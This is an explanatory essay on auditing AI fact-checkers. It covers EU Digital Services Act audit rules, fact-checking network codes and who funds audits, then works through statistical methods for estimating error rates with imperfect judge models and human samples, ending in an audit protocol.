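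Outsiders can learn something about retrieval from the links in those answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test in which six chatbots gave 12,600 answers about news from six regional BBC services, five of which do not publish in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were still mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. But links show only the pages a chatbot cited, not its queries, the pages it discarded or the searches that failed. They are also a poor sign of accuracy. In the ISD test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini did about equally well in English, although they used very different numbers and kinds of sources.

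### The European audit duty

Microsoft AI's chief executive told the BBC in 2026 that there was broad agreement on independent auditors with access to companies' systems. Full Fact quotes this with approval, but has no such access and no legal right to it. At the launch of research on chatbots and public services, Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said British regulation rests on principles instead of detailed rules (Computer Weekly, *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*).

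The European Union already requires some online services to give auditors access. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission designated X in April 2023.

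The platform must open all relevant data and its premises to the auditors, answer their questions and refrain from influencing the result. The law also sets conditions for the auditors:

- They may not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- They may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
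- Their fee may not depend on the result.
- They must have expertise in risk management and the necessary technical skills.

The auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, they recommend changes, and the platform has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the regulators receive the full text.

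These rules don't require an auditor to count wrong verdicts. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties, and no article sets a maximum error rate for a chatbot. The closest duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require the platform to assess risks such as harm to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable measures against them. A platform could assess the risk of false AI answers carefully, add a warning label and receive a positive opinion even if its chatbot was still wrong on one claim in ten.

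Community Notes fall within these duties because X presents them as a measure against misinformation. In December 2023, the Commission opened an investigation of X that included the effectiveness of Community Notes. Investigators in such a case assess whether the system reduces the spread of falsehoods on X, which depends on the notes' coverage and speed as well as their accuracy.

X's first audit covered the year to August 2024, before Grok's replies began in March 2025 and AI-written notes began that September. The second audit year included about five months of Grok's replies, so from then on an auditor could examine them as a source of risk. X must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok. The investigation was mainly about sexualized fake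 images, not wrong verdicts.

The EU's code of conduct on disinformation is more relevant because it includes commitments to work with fact-checkers. Since July 2025, auditors have had to check whether the platforms that signed it keep their commitments. X, then called Twitter, left the code in 2023, so its auditors have no such commitments to check.

Article 37 doesn't cover most AI fact-checkers. A small website such as Factually doesn't have 45 million users in the EU, and companies that sell verdicts to other businesses, as Genstrata does with GauntletScore, are not online platforms under the law. A chatbot that is not part of a platform must be audited only if the Commission designates it as a very large service.

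### How human fact-checkers prove their standards

Fact-checking organizations have their own system of outside assessment. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), based at the Poynter Institute in Florida, has a code that commits them to fairness towards all political sides, transparency about sources, funding and methods, and honest corrections. An outside assessor compares an applicant's policies and published articles with detailed criteria, and the network's board decides whether to accept it. Organizations have to renew their status regularly.

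The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, founded in 2022, has a similar code and uses independent assessors. Full Fact belongs to both networks, so others have assessed it, but as a publisher of fact-checks rather than as a tester of AI.

Both codes deal mainly with how an organization works. The assessor reads a sample of articles to see, for example, whether they link to primary sources, but doesn't recheck every claim to calculate an error rate. This is a sensible compromise for a newsroom that publishes a few articles a day, because each article has an editor and readers can follow the links and complain. When PolitiFact got the order of the Nobel ceremony wrong, Caulfield could show the mistake and PolitiFact updated its article.

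Some of these requirements would work for an AI fact-checker and others would not:

| Existing requirement | Could it apply to an AI fact-checker? |
|---|---|
| Auditor's access to data and staff (EU law) | Yes, if it includes search logs, prompts and exact model versions |
| Limits on other business with the auditor (EU law) | Yes, unchanged |
| One audit a year (EU law) | Only with tests in between, because the model can change at any time |
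| Links to primary sources (codes) | Yes, and software can check part of it |
| Political neutrality of staff (codes) | Not as written, but an auditor can test matching claims from different parties |
| A request to the claimant for evidence (codes) | Not for a reply that appears within a minute |
| A public corrections policy (codes) | Partly |

Applying the neutrality rule to a language model would require a very different audit. A newsroom can forbid its staff to campaign for a party, and an assessor can check whether the rule exists and whether anyone has broken it. A language model has no party membership to declare, so the auditor would have to examine its verdicts, for example by taking equally well-documented false claims from two parties and comparing how often the system refutes each set. This would require many more verdicts than the sample of articles a human assessor reads.

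Corrections are harder still. When a newspaper corrects an article, everyone who opens it afterwards sees the new text. A chatbot may have given the same wrong answer to thousands of people in private, and its developer would have to contact each of them to correct it. Correcting one answer also doesn't guarantee that the next will be right, as Grok's second answer about Mamdani shows. An equivalent rule for AI would require the company to find similar verdicts in its logs, notify the users where it can, and retest the claim after every update.

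### Who pays, who asks and who sees the logs

| Audit | Who pays | Who chooses what to test | Who sees the company's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's benchmark | Full Fact | Full Fact | No outsider |
| EBU and BBC study | The broadcasters | The broadcasters | No outsider |
| ISD's voting test | ISD | ISD, with advice from election officials | No outsider |
| Article 37 audit | The platform | The auditor, within the duties set by law | The auditor, and regulators if they ask |
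| Fact-checkers' codes | Partly the applicant, through fees | The network sets the criteria and the assessor applies them | The assessor sees articles and internal policies |

The main difficulty with audits of AI fact-checkers is that organizations that set their own questions don't see the system's logs, while the auditors allowed to see them are paid by the company they audit. An outside group can run a harsh test and publish the results without permission, but it can't find out why a verdict was wrong. If it depends on donations, it may also be unable to repeat the test every month.

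There is a good case for making companies pay for the audits. They create the need for the audit and earn money from the product, and a legal duty to pay makes the funding predictable. Examining logs, rerunning old model versions and hiring fact-checkers to recheck a large sample would cost more than most charities can afford. Companies in most countries also pay for audits of their accounts, under rules to limit conflicts of interest.

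The objection to audits paid for by the platform is mainly that the platform chooses the auditor. Article 37 forbids a fee that depends on the result, but the platform can still pick another firm next year. An auditor who hopes to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient, and can do so without being dishonest, for instance by testing easy claims or accepting the company's own definition of an error.

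An experiment on pollution suggests that changing these arrangements can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions, and those firms routinely reported values just under the legal limit when the real values were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. The economists made these changes together, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. Repeating a measurement of a chimney's emissions is also a more conclusive check than getting a second opinion on a disputed claim.

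The same arrangement could work for AI fact-checkers. Companies would pay into a fund, and a regulator or another independent body would assign the auditor. The auditor would write some of the questions in secret and draw the rest at random from claims users had submitted. The users' claims matter because a company that knows the usual test subjects can improve its answers on those alone.

Access to real questions raises a privacy problem, since people ask chatbots about their health, politics and neighbors. Auditors could read the logs under a duty of confidentiality, as they do under Article 37, and publish the verdicts with personal details removed. The company should also be able to contest a label in writing, with evidence, before publication. OpenAI's complaint about the missing images is one objection worth hearing, and readers could then judge whether the auditor had answered it.

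## Estimating a fact-checker's error rate with an imperfect judge

Even an auditor with full access to a company's logs could not check every verdict by hand. If a professional needs two hours per verdict, checking 10,000 would take 20,000 hours. A judge model can read them all at little cost, but it makes mistakes, so the share it flags is not the true error rate. To estimate that rate, the auditor can correct the judge's figure, have people check a sample, or combine the two.

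### From flags to an error rate

Suppose an AI fact-checker has issued 10,000 verdicts, and a judge with a catch rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent flags 1,600 of them, or 16 percent. The judge would flag 10 percent if every verdict were correct and 70 percent if every verdict were wrong. Sixteen is a tenth of the way from 10 to 70, so about a tenth of the verdicts are wrong.

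The general formula follows from counting the two kinds of flags. If e is the error rate, then:

flag rate = e × catch rate + (1 − e) × false alarm rate

Solving for e gives:

e = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the estimated error rate is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10. The 10,000 verdicts therefore include about 1,000 errors. The judge flagged 700 of them and missed 300, and its other 900 flags are false alarms. The formula estimates these totals but cannot identify the 300 missed errors.

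Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to judge models. The formula works even if the audited system is much better or worse than the one on which researchers measured the judge's two rates, provided the rates are the same for both systems.

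The estimated error rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate, because most verdicts are correct. If the false alarm rate were 12 percent instead of 10, the same 1,600 flags would imply an error rate of 6.9 percent. If the judge flagged only 8 percent of the verdicts, the formula would give a negative error rate, a sign that the assumed rates do not fit the system.

### When the judge shares the checker's mistakes

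A judge may catch most errors in a validation set (verdicts with known answers) but far fewer of a particular fact-checker's errors. This happens when the judge and the fact-checker make the same errors, for instance because they learned from similar data. The table compares the first audit with one in which the judge caught 90 percent of errors in the validation set but catches only 50 percent of this checker's errors. The false alarm rate is 10 percent in both.

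| | Catch rate in the formula | Real catch rate | Errors flagged | False alarms | Flag rate | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rates | 70% | 70% | 700 | 900 | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Shared error | 90% | 50% | 500 | 900 | 14% | 5% | 10% |

In the second audit, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5 percent, which is half the true error rate. The judge that looked better on the validation set produced the worse estimate, and the flag rate doesn't reveal the problem.

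*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers to exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler scored each judge by its catch rate minus its false alarm rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, mainly because it accepted too many of Gemma 3's wrong answers.

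Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected the grades with one set of rates for both models, Gemma fell even further behind, to 33 points. The correction formula divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so a small difference magnifies any mistake in the rates.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested the correction on texts from six AI systems, using a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck as the judge. They measured the judge's rates on one system's texts, used them to estimate the error rates of the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and human-labeled error rates, in percentage points.

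| Kind of text | Raw flag rate | Corrected with another system's rates | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction made the estimates more accurate for one kind of text and less accurate for the other three. It performed worst when the rates came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the most accurate of the six systems, which had made too few errors for the catch rate to be measured reliably. With those rates, the estimates for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were off by an average of 65.6 points.

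The last column shows a different remedy. MiniCheck gives each claim a score, and the researchers moved the cut-off for flagging claims until the flag rate matched one system's true error rate. This worked better on all four kinds of text, but it relies on missed errors and false alarms canceling out, which may not happen on another system.

These results support measuring the judge's rates on the audited system's own verdicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also recommends measuring each pair of model and judge separately. This is still necessary with a judge from another company, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors remained correlated across vendors and with each vendor's more expensive models.

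### What a human sample adds

Once people have checked a random sample of the system's verdicts, the auditor can also estimate the error rate by simply counting the wrong ones. With 400 verdicts and an error rate of 10 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.029

The estimate is then accurate to about 2.9 percentage points either way. The judge can improve on this by dividing the verdicts into two groups. In the first audit, about 44 percent of the flagged verdicts are wrong, but fewer than 4 percent of the unflagged ones are. Suppose people check 200 verdicts from each group, chosen at random, and find 88 errors among the flagged and seven among the unflagged. Scaling these up to the full groups gives:

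1,600 × 88/200 + 8,400 × 7/200 = 704 + 294 = 998 errors, or 10.0 percent

The margin is now about 2.4 points. Simple random sampling would need some 590 human checks to match it.

| Use of 400 human checks | Margin at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|
| Measure the judge's rates, then apply the formula | ±5.4 points |
| Count the errors in a random sample | ±2.9 points |
| Check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged verdicts | ±2.4 points |

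The formula does worst because a random sample of 400 contains only about 40 errors for measuring the catch rate, and small mistakes in estimating the false alarm rate also affect the result. If the judge caught 90 percent of errors and had a 5 percent false alarm rate, the formula's margin would be 2.7 points, slightly better than counting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found that human checks alone were more precise than the corrected judge results for all seven. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the two methods were almost equally precise. On an easier collection, the correction was more precise even with the older GPT-4.1-mini.

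The auditor needs the 200 unflagged verdicts because checking only flagged ones could reveal at most 700 of the 1,000 errors, with no way to estimate the other 300. Sampling both groups also protects the result from shared errors. In the second audit, people would expect to find about 71 errors in 200 flagged verdicts and 12 in 200 unflagged ones, which gives an estimated error rate of 10.1 percent, compared with 5 percent from the formula.

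In the extreme case, a judge flags nothing, as happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions. The study's judge recognized about a fifth of the kinds of problem that occurred. A flag rate of zero could mean that the system made no errors or that the judge missed them, so the study concludes that only independent human data can bound the error rate.

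The same study warns against mixing units. Its one-in-five figure is based on kinds of problem, but the correction requires the share of faulty conversation turns that the judge catches. An auditor of a fact-checker would make the same mistake by combining a catch rate per claim with a flag rate per post.

An auditor who uses a panel of judges still needs the unflagged sample. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. An auditor who had people check only the items the judges disagreed on could have missed many of these errors.

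The sample also gives a rough estimate of the judge's catch rate on this particular system. In the first audit, the estimate is 704/998, or 71 percent. But finding seven errors in 200 unflagged verdicts is compatible with about 140 to 590 missed errors overall, so the catch rate could be between roughly 54 and 83 percent.

None of these margins accounts for wrong human labels like those Seo and colleagues found in public test sets. If the human checkers mistakenly rejected 2 percent of correct verdicts, the estimated error rate would rise by 1.8 points, and a larger sample would not remove the bias.

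### Combining human and model labels

Statisticians have developed several ways to get more from the same human checks. Prediction-powered inference starts with the error rate in a random human sample and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky draw. Suppose people find 44 errors in 400 verdicts, or 11 percent. The judge flagged 17.5 percent of that sample but only 16 percent of all 10,000 verdicts, so the sample probably contains slightly too many errors. The adjusted estimate is:

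11 + λ × (16 − 17.5)

The weight λ depends on how well flags predict errors. For this judge it is about 0.4, which gives an estimated error rate of 10.4 percent with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. For a useless judge, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human result, so this method is safer than the correction formula when the judge is poor. It was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, but it still put Gemma's lead in biology at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

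Other methods are for choosing which verdicts people should check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorted GPT-5.5's exam answers into groups by the model's stated confidence, then used human labels from each group to estimate the model's overall accuracy. The true accuracy was 80.5 percent. When 200 labels were divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.5 points. When the labels were divided equally, it was 4.6 points, worse than the 2.8 expected from simple random sampling, because many labels went to tiny groups. An equal split works in the audit above because the smaller group, the flagged verdicts, contains most of the errors. The best split there would be about 135 flagged and 265 unflagged verdicts, but it would reduce the margin only from 2.4 to 2.3 points.

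The savings from such designs are often modest. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), varying the sampling rate between groups cut the number of human reviews by at most 12.9 percent, and only when the judge was reliable in one group and poor in another. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers software that can also account for the cost of each human and model label.

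*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method for auditors who don't want to fix the sample in advance. It combines several judges and chooses which items humans check as the results come in. "Anytime-valid" means the auditor can look at the interval repeatedly and stop early without making it misleading. The paper tests the method on simulated data with three judges, 10,000 items and a target of 2,000 human labels, a much larger share than humans could check in most audits of fact-checkers.

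An auditor who knows the judge's rates only roughly can report the error rate more honestly as a range than as a single number. With a flag rate of 16 percent, a false alarm rate of 10 percent and a catch rate between 50 and 90 percent, the error rate lies between 7.5 and 15 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into the estimate.

### How researchers test judges

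*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software released by the nonprofit research organization RAND for testing a judge before anyone relies on it. The software alters texts that the judge has to grade. Some changes should reverse the judgment, such as rewriting an acceptable answer so that it breaks the rules. Others should make no difference, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing the text or lengthening it without changing the content. The software also submits the same text several times to check whether the judgment changes.

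The team tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and two Claude models on four collections, none of which involved fact-checking. No judge was reliable on all four. On two of the collections, layout changes generally caused more trouble than paraphrases. An auditor comparing two fact-checkers could therefore mistake a difference in formatting for a difference in accuracy.

In a test on records of AI agents' work, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both 81 percent accurate, but Claude missed more violations and Gemini raised more false alarms. Claude caught 11 of 16 violations and wrongly flagged one of 16 acceptable records, while Gemini caught 14 and wrongly flagged four. If both kept these rates when judging a fact-checker with a 10 percent error rate, Claude would flag 12.5 percent of its verdicts as wrong and Gemini 31 percent. With only 16 records of each kind, these rates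 are very uncertain.

In the repeated runs, the judges' average scores were 83 percent on a collection about security risks, 68 percent on one about harmful content, and 38 percent when they had to grade essays from 1 to 6. Dev and colleagues scored the answers against an expected answer, so a low score could mean that a judge changed its answers between runs or that it repeated the same mistake every time. Most of the figures come from ten texts per collection.

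A judge can also give conflicting results when the form of the question changes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to score answers one at a time and then to choose the better of two. The scores conflicted with the choices for 23 percent of the pairs. An auditor who measures a catch rate with one set of instructions may therefore get a different rate with another.

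Godbole and Jia examined disagreement among five judges on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of claims and documents later used to test GauntletScore. GPT-4-Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had similar balanced accuracy, 76.2 and 77.4 percent. But on five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. A developer who studied only one judge's flags would see only some of the system's mistakes.

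Judges with nearly equal scores also gave very different error rates. People found that 19.2 percent of the claims in one system's summaries of broadcast interviews lacked support. GPT-4-Turbo put the figure at 6.3 percent and a small MiniCheck model put it at 31.4 percent, although their balanced accuracy on that dataset was almost identical. The gap grew when the researchers counted a summary as faulty if any claim in it lacked support. By that measure, people found 49 percent of the summaries faulty, compared with 19 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and 79 percent for MiniCheck. These judges are old, but the comparison of Jev and GPT-6 Astra showed that newer ones can have the same problem.

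### When models write and grade the test

Human-written tests are expensive and may leak into training data. *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) therefore used GPT-4o for nearly every step. GPT-4o divided fact-checking into types of task, wrote the claims and most of the evidence, checked its own questions, wrote reference answers and graded the tested model's responses from 1 to 10. After each round, it wrote harder questions based on that model's failures.

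The team tested 13 models. GPT-4o had the lowest share of poor responses (grade 3 or below) at 12.0 percent, followed by Qwen2.5-72B at 16.0 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 24.3 percent. This test cannot establish that GPT-4o deserved first place, although it was a strong model at the time and may have. If GPT-4o got a fact wrong, it could put the error in the reference answer, repeat it when taking the test and give itself a good grade. A model that answered correctly would then lose points.

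Three human annotators checked a sample of the material and accepted 90 percent of the reference answers, 87 percent of the evidence and 89 percent of the grades. The share of reference answers they rejected, 10 percent, was close to GPT-4o's failure rate and large enough to affect the differences between the leading models.

The researchers also started the process with human-written questions for three of the models, and the results barely changed. GPT-4o's share of poor responses on complex claims, for example, went from 14.1 to 14.2 percent. This suggests that the source of the first questions mattered little. The comparison does not test the circularity in grading, because GPT-4o still wrote the reference answers and graded the responses.

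The 12 percent also doesn't estimate how often GPT-4o misleads users, because the method deliberately looks for weak points and each model faced its own set of questions. The method also counts some correct verdicts as failures. In one case GPT-4o rightly accepted that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day, but the grader marked the answer wrong because GPT-4o's explanation converted 35 inches to 91 centimeters instead of 88.9. An automatic search like this can find errors that a random sample would miss, and people can then check them, but the error rate should come from a separate random sample.

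### A short audit protocol

An auditor with access to the logs could combine these methods as follows:

1. Define an error before looking at any results. The definition should cover needless abstentions and correct verdicts with false explanations, and it should settle whether the unit is a claim or a whole post.
2. Draw 10,000 recent verdicts at random from the logs, and record the versions of the fact-checker and the judge.
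3. Run the judge on all of them with fixed instructions. Run it five times on a few hundred to see how often its answer changes.
4. Select 200 flagged and 200 unflagged verdicts at random. Two people check each claim against original sources without seeing the judge's opinion, and a third settles disagreements. They can also answer that the available evidence does not settle the claim.
5. Calculate the error rate from the two groups, with its margin. Report the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate on this system as well, and do not borrow them from another.
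6. Add seeded false claims. Change one detail in each of 100 true claims, such as 8 percent to 40 percent in the claim about Eastmere's library budget, and submit both versions among ordinary requests. Even if the fact-checker rejects all 100 false versions, it could still accept about 3 percent of such claims. Report this result separately, because invented errors may be easier to detect than real ones.
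7. Withhold evidence. Take 100 claims that a single document settles, remove that document from the evidence packet and run the fact-checker again with its search switched off. The right response is normally "not enough information". Recent or obscure claims work best, since the model is less likely to know the answer from training. Give any definite verdicts to the judge with the same packet, and count how many it approves.
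8. Publish the counts, the definition of an error and as many of the checked verdicts as privacy allows. Draw a new human sample whenever the company changes the fact-checker's model or search system, or the auditor changes the judge.
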